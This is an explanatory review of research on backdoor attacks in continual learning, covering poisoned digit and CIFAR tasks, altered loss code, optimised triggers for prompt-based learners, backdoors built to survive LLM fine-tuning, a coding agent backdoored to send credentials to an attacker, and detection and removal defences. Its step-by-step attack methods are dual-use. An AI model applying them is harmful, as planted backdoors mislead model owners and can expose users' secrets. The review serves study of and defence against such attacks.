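In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) attacked a small network that used EWC to learn five tasks of handwritten digits. They put a grey square of 3×3 pixels in the corner of 1% of the training images and gave those images a wrong label. They always targeted the first task, but poisoned only the training data of later tasks. They then added the square to some of the first task's test images.

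They called the result a false memory, by analogy with people who remember an event differently after being misinformed about it. The term is a little misleading, because the network had not forgotten the first task. Without the square, it still classified 96 to 99% of that task's images correctly.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the first task when half of its test images had the square. In one version the tasks were digits with their pixels scrambled differently for each task, and in the other, pairs of digits.

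| Tasks poisoned | Scrambled digits | Pairs of digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (and no squares in the test) | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Last four | 68.6 | 76.1 |
| Last two | 90.4 | 76.0 |
| Last one | 91.4 | 75.1 |

If the unmarked half kept its usual accuracy, these figures imply that with only the last task poisoned, the network still got about 85% of the marked scrambled digits right, so the backdoor mostly failed. On pairs of digits, they imply that it got about 54% of the marked images right, roughly what it would score by giving them all the same answer.

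Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, hid the trigger by brightening a frame around each digit by 3% of the range from black to white, which a network can detect but people can't see. They poisoned 1% of every task except the first and tested five methods, including EWC and generative replay. On rotated digits, accuracy on the first task fell from 87–97% to 10–12% when every test image except the 0s had the frame. The network labelled nearly all the framed images "0", so it got only the real 0s right.

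In a follow-up, *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) poisoned 1% of the data in the last task alone and got almost the same result on rotated digits. The attack also worked on colour photographs. With generative replay, 98 to 100% of triggered images got the attacker's label on both house numbers and CIFAR-10. However, attacking generative replay required more access, because the system keeps rehearsing clean versions of the first task. The attacker had to obtain real images from that task, add the trigger and put them in the last task's data.

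In 2020, Umer and colleagues wrote that the model "will not forget this misinformation over time". Their experiments couldn't show this because the last task in all three studies was among the poisoned ones, so no clean training came between the poison and the test.

### Ordinary backdoors weaken

Guo and colleagues planted their backdoors in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks and then trained on four clean ones. They tried three existing attacks:

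- BadNets puts the same patch on every poisoned image and gives those images a wrong label.
- The dynamic attack also uses wrong labels, but its patch varies from image to image.
- The clean-label attack, Narcissus, adds a faint pattern and leaves the labels correct.

To see when each attack failed, the researchers tracked a photograph of a dog that the trigger was supposed to make the network label "cat". They mapped which parts of the picture the network's answer depended on. At first it depended on the trigger in the corner, but as the network learned more tasks, the dog's face came to matter more and the answer went back to "dog". The answer changed back at task 2 for the clean-label attack, task 3 for BadNets and task 4 for the dynamic attack.

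Those failure points come from one photograph and one system, which used generative replay. That system reached only 64% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data, compared with 81 to 91% for the other five methods the team tried.

Under LwF, which reached 88%, the three backdoors also declined, but their success rates still averaged 73 to 75% over the five tasks. A backdoor that worked perfectly for three tasks and never again would have averaged only 60%. Ordinary backdoors therefore seem to weaken a good deal without disappearing. (The team's own two attacks, which tamper with the training process, averaged 90 and 92%.)

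### Why the trigger goes first

Later training can weaken a backdoor without targeting it. Once the poisoned batch is gone, the loss no longer rewards the network for responding to the trigger, so further updates can change the weights that produce that response.

Guo and colleagues measured this drift in a network learning the same five CIFAR-10 tasks. After the first task, they used Fisher information to pick 200 neurons (small computing units, each with its own weights) that were important to that task, and another 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random neurons by 0.36. The gap widened with each task. The important neurons probably changed less because the tasks mostly relied on different neurons. No two tasks shared more than 6.4% of the neurons they relied on.

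They then tested whether a backdoor's location matters by using one of their own attacks to tie the trigger either to the important neurons or to random ones. With the important neurons, the loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks, so the backdoor kept working. With random neurons, the loss rose sharply from task 2 onwards. This is the best evidence for their explanation because it compares the same attack in two locations.

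A simplified calculation suggests why an ordinary backdoor gets so little protection from EWC. Suppose a share p of the first task's images have the trigger. EWC estimates the importance of each weight by averaging over that task's images, so

F_i = (1 − p) F_i^clean + p F_i^trig

where F_i^clean and F_i^trig are how much weight i matters to a typical clean image and a typical triggered one. If p is 5%, a weight that matters only to triggered images gets a twentieth of the protection it would get if every image depended on it.

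In a simple example, one weight is used only by clean images and another only by triggered images, and each has an importance of 100 to the images that use it. EWC gives them importances of 95 and 5. With λ = 1 and the same pull of 1 from a new task, the first weight moves by about 0.01 and the second by 0.2. The loss rises by about 0.006 on clean images and by 2 on triggered images. But if both kinds of image depend on the same weight, its importance is 100 and it hardly moves. A backdoor is therefore safest in weights that the legitimate task also needs.

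LwF has a different gap, because it preserves the network's old outputs only on the new task's images. If none of those images contains the trigger, the network's response to it can change even while the rest of the network stays fairly stable.

The team also found that penalty methods moved the weights less than replay methods did, but this comparison is rougher. It used a small network, and its measure adds up the weight changes in a layer before taking the size of the total, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel.

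### How both findings can hold

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor early in a series of ten scrambled-digit tasks, then kept training on clean data. They tested 11 learning methods. To plant the backdoor, they put a 6×6 checkerboard on 5% of one task's images and gave those images a wrong label.

When they poisoned the first task, the backdoor outlasted nine clean ones. With generative replay, accuracy on triggered images was close to zero on every later task. For EWC, poisoning just 0.1% of the first task cut average accuracy on triggered images to 14%, about 80 points below normal. (Unlike the attack success rate, this measure counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker.)

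The backdoor spread less well to tasks the network had already learned. When the team poisoned the last task instead, accuracy on triggered images from earlier tasks fell by only about 30% under generative replay. They suggest that the network's existing knowledge, which the learning method protects, competes with the new trigger. This fits Umer and colleagues' weak result from poisoning only the last task of scrambled digits. Rotated digits look much more alike from task to task, which may be why a trigger from the last task worked so easily on the first.

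The attack was weaker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because the learners retained little of what they learned from these harder images, including the backdoor. They expected better learners to be more vulnerable.

| Study | What the attacker poisoned | Clean tasks afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and colleagues | The last one, two or four of five digit tasks | 0 | Worked on pairs of digits; much weaker on scrambled digits unless all four were poisoned |
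| Umer and Polikar | The last of five tasks, digits or photographs | 0 | Worked on nearly all triggered images |
| Zhong and colleagues | The first of ten scrambled-digit tasks | 9 | Still worked |
| Zhong and colleagues | The first of five CIFAR-10 tasks | 4 | Still had some effect, but weaker |
| Guo and colleagues | The first of five CIFAR-10 tasks | 4 | Weakened over time; average success 73 to 75% under LwF |

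A backdoor's survival depends on both the time since poisoning and how well the learner remembers its tasks in general. Some of the difference may also come from the tasks themselves. A checkerboard that always means the same thing is a very useful cue when the pixels of the digits are scrambled differently each time, but less useful when the network has learned to recognize dogs and cats.

An attacker who gets several chances may not need a lasting trigger. Zhong and colleagues also poisoned 1% of tasks 2, 5 and 8, which worked about as well as poisoning 5% of a single task. In another test, they split the checkerboard into strips, put different strips in different tasks, and activated the backdoor with the whole pattern. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into any one task, the chance of getting into at least one of ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

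### Rehearsing the victim's future

An attacker with only one chance can prepare the trigger for the training that will follow. Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024), in *Attack On Prompt*, did this against systems that keep a large pre-trained model frozen and learn a pool of prompts. Their attacker is one of many data suppliers and provides the images for a single class. This attacker can't see the victim's model or anyone else's data, and all the labels stay correct. The attack has five steps:

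1. Train a substitute prompt-based learner on some public images, together with the attacker's own class.
2. Search for one faint pattern that makes this learner assign images to the attacker's class.
3. Train the substitute further on different public images, as the victim will train on new tasks.
4. Alternate between a little more training and further adjustments to the pattern, for five or ten rounds.
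5. Add the pattern to at most 25 images of the attacker's class and deliver the data.

The pattern changes each pixel by at most 6% of its range. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker adds the same pattern at three times that strength.

The prompts make this possible because the attack can steer triggered images towards a prompt that clean images rarely use. In one of the systems, the prompt that best matched triggered images was the worst match for clean ones. The system compares the prompts' keys with numbers from the frozen model, so later training can change only the keys, the prompts and the final classifier, not how the frozen model encodes a triggered image.

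Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on 200 classes of objects, mostly in drawings and other artwork, and split the classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. In the main experiments, the attacker's class was in the first task, and the 25 images made up 0.1% of the whole dataset. On two of the methods, the team also tried putting the class in the fourth or the last of ten tasks, and the attack worked at least as well. The table gives the final attack success rate in per cent for four of the six methods the team attacked.

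| Learning method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| DualPrompt | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2 | 96.6 | 71.3 |

Accuracy on clean images changed by about one percentage point at most. The backdoor faded somewhat over longer sequences, most of all with CODA-Prompt. That method blends all its prompts instead of selecting a few, so prompts learned from clean data still influence the answer when the trigger is present.

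Narcissus, the clean-label attack that failed first for Guo and colleagues, faded here too. On bird photographs split into five tasks, its success rate was between 10 and 58%, depending on the learning method and the public images the attacker used. The new attack's success rate was above 99.9% in every case.

A trigger designed this way may not be a backdoor. If the attacker searches hard enough for a pattern that makes a model answer "cat", the pattern may also fool unpoisoned models, in which case its survival isn't evidence that the victim model remembers the poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues found this problem when they used the usual loss function: their pattern made unpoisoned models assign 34 to 97% of images to the attacker's class. That loss compares classes with each other, which encourages the search to push the target class far above the rest. With a loss that scores each class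 separately, the figure fell to 0%, so the successes in the table do depend on the 25 poisoned images.

### One trigger for every state of the model

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, presented at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, extends the idea to ordinary class-incremental learners, whose weights can all change. Its attack, PBTO, trains a substitute model on a series of made-up tasks and records the weights along the way, θ_1 to θ_K. It then looks for a single trigger δ that works at every stage. In simplified form, the attacker solves

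minimise over δ: Σ_{k=1}^{K} Σ_x L(f(x + δ; θ_k), y*)

where y* is the attacker's chosen label and f(x + δ; θ_k) is the model's answer to a triggered image at stage k. A trigger that works only on the first set of weights scores badly in this sum. The attacker hopes that the victim's real weights will follow a path similar enough to the simulated one.

PBTO also ties the trigger to the network's early layers. Guo and colleagues found that neurons important to a task stay stable. The PBTO paper argues that the strongest existing attack relies on this stability, and that the assumption fails in class-incremental learning. Guo and colleagues ran their attacks on networks that knew which task each image came from. Without that information, a network has to separate each new class from all the old ones, so later training is probably more likely to change the neurons that old tasks use. In the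 paper's tests, PBTO's final success rate stayed high on every benchmark, while other attacks' rates dropped substantially.

PBTO relies on the early layers continuing to compute the same things. Guo and colleagues also found that five of the six learning methods changed the earlier layers of their small digit network more than the last, which seems to conflict with this. But a layer might keep detecting the same edges and textures even if its weights change somewhat. The two teams also used different networks and settings, so it isn't clear how far the results conflict.

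As with the prompt attack, a trigger that PBTO has optimised against many models might also fool an unpoisoned one. Its success rate on a clean model therefore matters as much as its success rate on the victim.

### When better memory protects the backdoor

All of these lasting attacks attach the trigger to something that later training tends not to change, either a set of important neurons, a frozen model or the early layers. Continual learning methods that keep more of the network unchanged give an attacker more of these places to choose from.

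Attackers can also use these methods. *Flatness aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) splits backdoor training into two tasks. The network first learns the backdoor, then continual learning techniques move the network to weights where further training is less likely to remove it. The attack also favours flat regions, where the loss changes little when the weights move. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) takes a related approach to language models.

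Replay can preserve a backdoor more directly. Suppose 500 of the first task's 10,000 images are poisoned, and a system with a 500-image buffer sees 50,000 images in total. Under reservoir sampling, the buffer will end up with about 100 images from the first task, about five of them poisoned. The network therefore keeps training on that task's images with the trigger in about 5% of them, as in the original data. Guo and colleagues compared the ordinary backdoors on LwF and generative replay, neither of which stores real images, so ordinary backdoors might last longer in a system that does.

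Generative replay can still copy a trigger. Zhong and colleagues poisoned a first task of 0s and 1s with a checkerboard trigger, and the generator later drew the checkerboard on 2s and 3s, which they had not poisoned. This depends on how good the generator is and on the trigger being the same every time. Kang and colleagues' attack relied on triggers that varied too much for the generator to copy.

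Keeping tasks apart limits a backdoor's spread. XdG, one of the methods Zhong and colleagues tested, gives each task its own random subset of neurons. When they also gave the networks the identity of each image's task, the backdoor spread across tasks much less with XdG than with the other methods they examined. This protects the other tasks but leaves the backdoor in the poisoned one, and it works only if the task is known.

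A defender could instead let the network forget the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats backdoor removal as a forgetting problem. But loosening the protection on every weight would make the network lose legitimate knowledge too, and backdoors that share weights with that knowledge would be among the last to be forgotten.

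Learners that remember old tasks well tend to keep backdoors too, but there are exceptions. In the 20-task experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, CODA-Prompt and HiDe-Prompt both finished with about 71% accuracy on clean images, against about 61% for L2P, yet the backdoor was weaker in both than in L2P. These methods differ in many ways besides memory, so a fairer test would plant the same backdoor in one kind of learner and vary only how strongly it protects old knowledge. None of the experiments above did this. Still, the CODA-Prompt result suggests that a learner can retain its tasks well and lose much of a backdoor if clean knowledge contributes to every answer.

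## How does a backdoor enter through the training process?

Most of the backdoors described so far enter through the training data. An attacker can also leave the owner's stored dataset unchanged and alter what the training process does with it. The attacker can then choose where in the network to put the backdoor, or replant it at every update, so that its survival doesn't depend on chance.

### Altering the loss code

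The training code that calculates the loss is a good target because every weight change depends on its output. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only this calculation, without ever seeing the data, the training run or the finished model.

The altered code copies genuine examples in memory while the network trains, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's label. It then returns a combined loss:

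L_total = α L(f(x; θ), y) + (1 − α) L(f(x⁺; θ), y*)

Here x and y are genuine examples and their labels, x⁺ are the triggered copies, and y* is the attacker's label. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is lower when the network gives the triggered copies the attacker's label. The rest of the training code is unchanged and minimises the total loss as usual.

If α is badly chosen, the network fails to learn one of the two tasks, and this attacker can't experiment to find a good value. The code therefore recalculates α during training, setting it to the value that makes the combined gradient as short as possible. A small step against that gradient lowers both losses, if any step can. Suppose the main-task gradient is three times as long as the backdoor gradient and at right angles to it. The main task then gets a weight of 0.1 and the backdoor 0.9, and both losses fall at the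 same rate.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, using ResNet18, an 18-layer network. Accuracy on clean images was 65.3% with or without the backdoor, and the backdoored network labelled 99% of images as "hen" when they contained a nine-pixel pattern. The attack also worked when the altered code ran only while fine-tuning a trained network, which they compare to a daily update. In that case, changing a single pixel activated the backdoor, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.2 points.

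Some backdoor triggers can occur naturally. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 82 million weights to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and added a backdoor meant to make it classify any review mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive. It did so for 98% of reviews with his name, up from 53% without the attack, while overall accuracy barely changed.

These experiments show that one corrupted training run can plant a backdoor. They don't show whether it would survive clean updates afterwards.

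### Running the altered code in every task

Guo and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, adapted this idea to continual learning in two attacks. In the Blind Task Backdoor, the altered loss code runs in every task. It again adds a triggered term to the clean one:

L_blind = L(f(x; θ), y) + λ L(f(x⁺; θ), y*)

The code makes triggered copies of only a small share of the examples, so λ gives those copies extra weight to keep the clean examples from having far more effect on training.

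The attack also limits forgetting. While the network learns a new task, the combined loss on each earlier task j must satisfy

L_j (now) ≤ L_j (before) + τ

where τ is 5% of the task's original loss. If that loss was 0.40, it may rise to 0.42, and the code penalises anything beyond that. Because the combined loss includes the triggered term, this protects the backdoor along with the legitimate task. The malicious code is in effect a continual learning method itself, and under LwF the attacked network did slightly better than the others on the last two tasks.

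The code needs examples from an earlier task to measure the loss on that task, but a learner without a replay buffer has usually discarded them. Guo and colleagues don't explain where the code would get them.

The blind attack provides little evidence about how long a backdoor lasts unaided, because the code can strengthen it in every task. The second attack is a harder test of persistence.

### Controlling a single task

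In the Latent Task Backdoor, the attacker controls the training for one task and the owner trains honestly on all the others. This could happen when a company downloads a network someone else trained and then trains it on new tasks, even if the company's own code and data are clean.

The attacker minimises

L_latent = L(f(x⁺; θ), y*) + max(0, L(f(x; θ), y) − ε)

The first term is again the loss on triggered examples. The second is the amount by which the clean loss exceeds ε, or zero if it doesn't, where ε is a tenth of the triggered loss. If the triggered loss is 0.5 and the clean loss is 0.2, then ε is 0.05 and the total is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. Once the clean loss drops below ε, training concentrates on the trigger. But ε shrinks as the network learns the trigger, so the clean loss has to keep falling to stay below it.

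The attacker also wants to put the backdoor in weights that later training won't change. With access to only one task, the attacker can't observe which weights those are. But Guo and colleagues' measurements of drift showed that a task's important weights tend to stay stable, so the attacker ranks weights by their Fisher information, a measure of importance, takes roughly the top 2%, and ties the trigger to most of these.

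EWC protects weights by the same measure, so the attacker puts the backdoor exactly where its penalty is strongest. The placement also helps with methods that have no such penalty: the team's comparison of important and random neurons used A-GEM, a faster version of gradient episodic memory. (The paper's appendix suggests that the random neurons changed about three times as much as the important ones, not seven times as in the main text.)

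### How well the two attacks worked

Guo and colleagues tested both attacks on six learning methods, three image datasets and two networks, for 36 combinations per attack. In the main experiments they put a small square on 5% of the first task's images (4% according to the paper's overview). The latent attack's success rate averaged about 90% and never fell below 82%. The blind attack averaged about 94%, so running the malicious code in every task added only about four percentage points.

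The table gives the results, as percentages, for ResNet18 on the five CIFAR-10 tasks. SI is a method similar to EWC that estimates each weight's importance during training.

| Learning method | Accuracy without attack | Blind: success / accuracy | Latent: success / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 81 | 95 / 80 | 90 / 80 |
| EWC | 86 | 95 / 82 | 90 / 82 |
| XdG | 86 | 89 / 81 | 82 / 78 |
| LwF | 88 | 95 / 84 | 90 / 83 |
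| Generative replay | 64 | 94 / 59 | 89 / 63 |
| A-GEM | 91 | 92 / 88 | 93 / 88 |

Each task here has only two classes and the network is given the task identity, so any mistake on a triggered image produces the attacker's label. Random guessing would therefore produce that label 50% of the time, not 10%. Rates of 82 to 95% are still well above that.

The latent attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between 1 and 8 points. On pairs of handwritten digits, where EWC and A-GEM had scored almost 100%, it lowered their accuracy by 7 or 8 points with ResNet18. The paper calls the loss of accuracy minimal, but a team used to near-perfect results would probably notice a drop that large, although it might not suspect an attack.

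The paper describes the trigger as a square of pixels set to 0 in the bottom right corner, but 0 is normally the value of the empty background in the digit images. Such a square would change the photographs but usually not the digits, so the team must have processed the digits differently or used another value.

The latent attack also worked with other triggers. A square with random colours and positions lowered its success rate by only 2 to 5 points, although the attack placed the square on 15% of the first task's images to compensate. An orange ball in photographed scenes activated the backdoor 86% of the time under LwF and 82% under generative replay. In separate tests on digits, starting the attack in a later task made little difference.

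The latent attack also worked against two published defences, SentiNet and I-BAU, when it was adapted to each. SentiNet lowered its success rate from 90% to 89.5%, and I-BAU lowered it to 88%.

### The text experiment

The team also tried the latent attack on BERT, a pre-trained language model, to which they added two layers. They divided a collection of online newsgroup posts into ten tasks with two topics each and trained the model with XdG. In the first task, they added the name of the baseball player Ray Lankford to 10% of the hockey posts, so that the model would classify them as baseball.

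The success rate averaged 93.4% over the ten tasks and was lowest on the last one, at 85%. Accuracy on clean posts fell by less than one point per task on average.

This result is harder to interpret than the image ones. A baseball player's name is evidence that a post is about baseball, so an unpoisoned model might sometimes make the same mistake. Guo and colleagues don't report how often it would. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did run this comparison for their film reviews, so the rise from 53% to 98% is informative. Guo and colleagues also used only XdG, which is designed to limit interference between tasks.

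### What happens without control of training

A later experiment suggests how much the latent attack depends on controlling the training run. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) recreated the attack as data poisoning, with triggers and wrong labels on 5% of the images in every task. The learners shared a large pre-trained image network with frozen weights.

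On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was between 9 and 25% against five common replay-based learners, compared with 82 to 94% in the original study. It did worse than BadNets, the simple patch attack, against four of the five. It did better against some other systems, reaching 79% in one case.

Several things changed at once, so this wasn't a replication. Most of the network was frozen, which left few weights for the backdoor. The learners also had to choose among all the classes seen so far, without knowing the task. Each number comes from a single training run. Still, the attack uses an ordinary trigger, and its advantage seems to come from where the attacker puts the backdoor, which an attacker can't control with poisoned data alone.

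### Training a backdoor to resist clean updates

An attacker can also prepare the whole network for the owner's later training. *Flatness aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) presents a two-stage attack of this kind. The attacker trains the network before handing it over, and the owner then fine-tunes it on clean data.

The attacker rehearses that fine-tuning in advance:

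1. Train the network on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, using an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss.
2. Continue on clean examples alone, in small steps, with a penalty such as EWC's to keep the network close to where the first stage ended.

If later training moves a weight by d, the loss on triggered images rises by about ½hd², where h measures how sharply that loss curves. The latent attack keeps d small by using weights that hardly move, while the flatness method is meant to make h small, so that the same movement harms the backdoor less. For example, if a weight moves by 0.2, the triggered loss rises by 2 when h is 100 but by only 0.02 when h is 1.

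The next table shows how much each part contributed. It gives the percentage success rate of a BadNets trigger after three kinds of clean fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The second, NAD, fine-tunes one copy of the network and uses it to teach another. The third, FT-SAM, searches for flat regions itself.

| Attacker's training | Ordinary fine-tuning | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 | 3 |
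| Flat regions only | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| Second stage with EWC only | 41 | 80 | 6 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two parts defeated all three methods only when combined. The combined attack was weaker on ten ImageNet classes, where it still succeeded 74 to 86% of the time.

However, the owner in these tests fine-tuned on more data from the same classes for at most 50 passes. The study didn't test training on different classes, as a continual learner would do, which may change the weights much more.

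Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on the learning rate, so a claim that one survives is hard to interpret without it. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that reasons with internal lists of numbers instead of words. After 25 passes of fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time if the learning rate was 0.00003 or lower. At 0.0001, it worked between 0 and 69% of the time, depending on another training setting.

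Much of this evidence comes from small networks. Guo and colleagues used two networks, the smaller of which has only two filters in each of its five convolutional layers. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights. All the flatness results come from ResNet18 and two older image classifiers. The tests of altered loss code on ImageNet, a large dataset, also used ResNet18.

Work on language models has begun to fill this gap. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tests whether backdoors survive further training on programming and mathematics. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) puts the attack entirely in the model's code, without tampering with the weights. The code collects secrets from the owner's private data during fine-tuning. Although this attack steals data rather than causing misclassification, it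 shows that malicious training code is a problem for language models too.

### What an inspector would find

In the blind attack, someone who checked the stored dataset would find nothing wrong, because the code makes the triggered copies after the data has passed any earlier check. Lin and colleagues' proposed defence filters suspicious examples out of each new batch, so it would have nothing to remove. An inspector would need to record what enters the network during the loss calculation. In the latent attack, the owner may never receive the first task's data, and the data for every later task is clean.

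Code review could expose the blind attack, because the lines that add triggers and change labels are visible in the code. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that automatic tests gave reviewers little help. In three popular machine learning libraries, the tests checked only the dimensions of the loss output, not whether its value was right. The attack's extra calculations take time and memory, but few teams know exactly how much a normal run should use.

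One proposed defense is to compare the sequence of calculations behind the loss with a trusted copy at every training step, since an attack that adds a term to the loss can work even if it runs in only some steps. This may be harder in continual learning. EWC and replay add legitimate terms to the loss, so a malicious one stands out less, and the trusted copy would have to change whenever the training method changed.

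If the compromised task ran elsewhere, reviewing the owner's code wouldn't reveal the latent attack, and the weights would be the main evidence left. An owner who had saved the network before that task could compare the two versions, but normal training changes weights too. If the attacker supplied the original network, the owner has no earlier version to compare.

Inspecting a model's weights can reveal a backdoor even when the trigger is unknown. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that tested detectors on large sets of clean and backdoored models. The report scores detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. One detector that used only statistics of the weights scored between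 0.72 and 0.99 in seven rounds of tests, reaching 0.99 in three of them but only 0.75 on object detection.

Such detectors work best on small models and must learn from a reference set of similar models, some clean and some backdoored. A continual learner changes with every task, so a reference set made for one stage might not suit the next. Guo and colleagues didn't test their attacks against these detectors. Such a detector might do fairly well on networks as small as theirs, particularly because the latent attack shifts a chosen group of weights.

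An owner who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, and Zhu and colleagues show that a low attack success rate after cleaning can be misleading. After cleaning with each of three leading removal methods, a few passes of retraining on data containing a small number of triggered examples usually brought the rate back above 80%. Clean models resisted the same retraining. In a continual learner, an attacker who could slip a few triggered examples into a later update might revive a backdoor that the owner thought was gone.

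## What changes when a language model is updated repeatedly?

Developers build language models in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on examples of the answers or actions the developer wants, and reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks. Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, as in any continual learning.

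Different companies may carry out different stages of training. The makers of the programming tool Cursor built their Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, another company's model. They gave it more pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). A company that builds on another company's model inherits any backdoor already in the weights.

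Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, can also learn without any change to their weights, by writing notes during one task and reading them during later ones. An attacker can therefore interfere with the notes as well as with weight updates.

### A backdoor planted before release

Ordinary backdoors tend to fade as training continues, in both image classifiers and language models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (December 2025) presents P-Trojan, an attack meant to prevent this. The attacker acts only before releasing the model, and does not control or know about users' later fine-tuning.

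The attacker first picks a task the model should keep doing well. In the main experiments, this was judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The attacker then searches for a trigger of 3 to 15 tokens, chosen so that learning the backdoor changes the model in much the same direction as learning the ordinary task. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the model on a mixture of clean and triggered reviews. In these experiments, the trigger made the model reply that it couldn't answer, a harmless stand-in for whatever a real attacker might want.

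The researchers then simulated an unsuspecting user. They fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews, which should help to remove a backdoor, and then on programming and maths problems. The table shows the success rates (%) of four attacks on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Attack | At release | After clean reviews | After programming and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare tokens | 46 | 0 | 0 |
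| Trigger optimised only to produce the reply | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Direct editing of the weights | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

P-Trojan also finished with a success rate of 99 or 100% on two other small models. Editing the weights directly produced a backdoor that lasted just as well but worked only about half the time, so P-Trojan's method isn't the only way to make a backdoor last.

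The last column depends on a detail of the user's training. To keep the model good at judging reviews, the researchers replayed clean reviews while it learned programming and maths. They also tried training without replay, and a method that freezes some of the weights:

| Fine-tuning method | Backdoor success | Film reviews | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67 | 81 | 46 | 46 |
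| All weights, with replay | 100 | 88 | 41 | 46 |
| Some weights frozen | 100 | 95 | 58 | 10 |

Both methods of reducing forgetting also preserved the backdoor. Replay did so even though the replayed reviews were clean and none contained the trigger, so poisoned examples in the replay buffer were not the cause.

The backdoor may have made the model worse at maths. After the same fine-tuning, a model without a backdoor scored 59% on maths, against 41% for the P-Trojan model. But the P-Trojan model scored 58% when the researchers trained on programming and maths first and on clean reviews last, and the backdoor still worked 98% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the optimised trigger works on an unpoisoned model. This matters because an optimised trigger can fool a model that nobody has poisoned, as Nguyen and colleagues showed in their work on prompts.

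### Why aligning the backdoor with the main task helps

The calculation behind BrainWash also applies here, with the aim reversed. Let g_clean be the gradient of the loss on ordinary examples and g_trig the gradient of the loss on triggered ones. A training step of size α on clean data changes the triggered loss by roughly

−α g_trig · g_clean

A P-Trojan attacker looks for a trigger that makes the gradient of the backdoor loss point in a similar direction to the gradient of the clean training loss. Clean training then also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor.

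The paper measures agreement by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the smallest model, the cosine was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the fixed trigger. After the model was trained on clean reviews, the P-Trojan backdoor still worked every time, and the fixed-trigger backdoor worked 70% of the time.

However, 0.20 is still positive, so the formula predicts that clean training should have strengthened the fixed-trigger backdoor slightly, which it didn't. The prediction may have been wrong because the researchers measured the gradients at the model's last layer instead of across all its weights. The gradients also change as training proceeds.

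The paper also derives a limit on how much one update can weaken the backdoor:

triggered loss after ≤ triggered loss before + (β/2)Δ² − vGΔ cos φ

The loss can't rise as long as Δ ≤ 2vG cos φ / β, where Δ is how far the weights move, φ is the angle between the gradients, and β, v and G are positive constants. Raising cos φ from 0.20 to 0.60 therefore triples how far the weights can move before the attacker risks a higher loss. The result assumes that the model stays at least as good at the original task. Replay helps to ensure this, which may be why the backdoor did worse without replay.

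### A test on software agents

Zhan and colleagues tested a similar idea on agents that fix software bugs. The backdoor made the agent send a file of secret credentials to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. The developer fine-tuned the agent on clean examples of bug fixing and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

An ordinary backdoor worked every time at first. For comparison, the team trained another version to be stronger and better aligned with clean fine-tuning. The attacker's bug-fixing examples differed from the developer's. The table shows success rates as percentages.

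| Model size (weights) | Ordinary: after fine-tuning / after reinforcement learning | Prepared: after fine-tuning / after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 / 7 | 21 / 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 / 20 | 74 / 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 / 8 | 37 / 36 |

Nearly all the erasure happened during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning made little difference, perhaps partly because its learning rate was a hundred times lower. These results fit the gradient explanation better than the film-review results do, because the ordinary backdoors' gradients opposed those of clean training at all three sizes, and preparation made them agree slightly.

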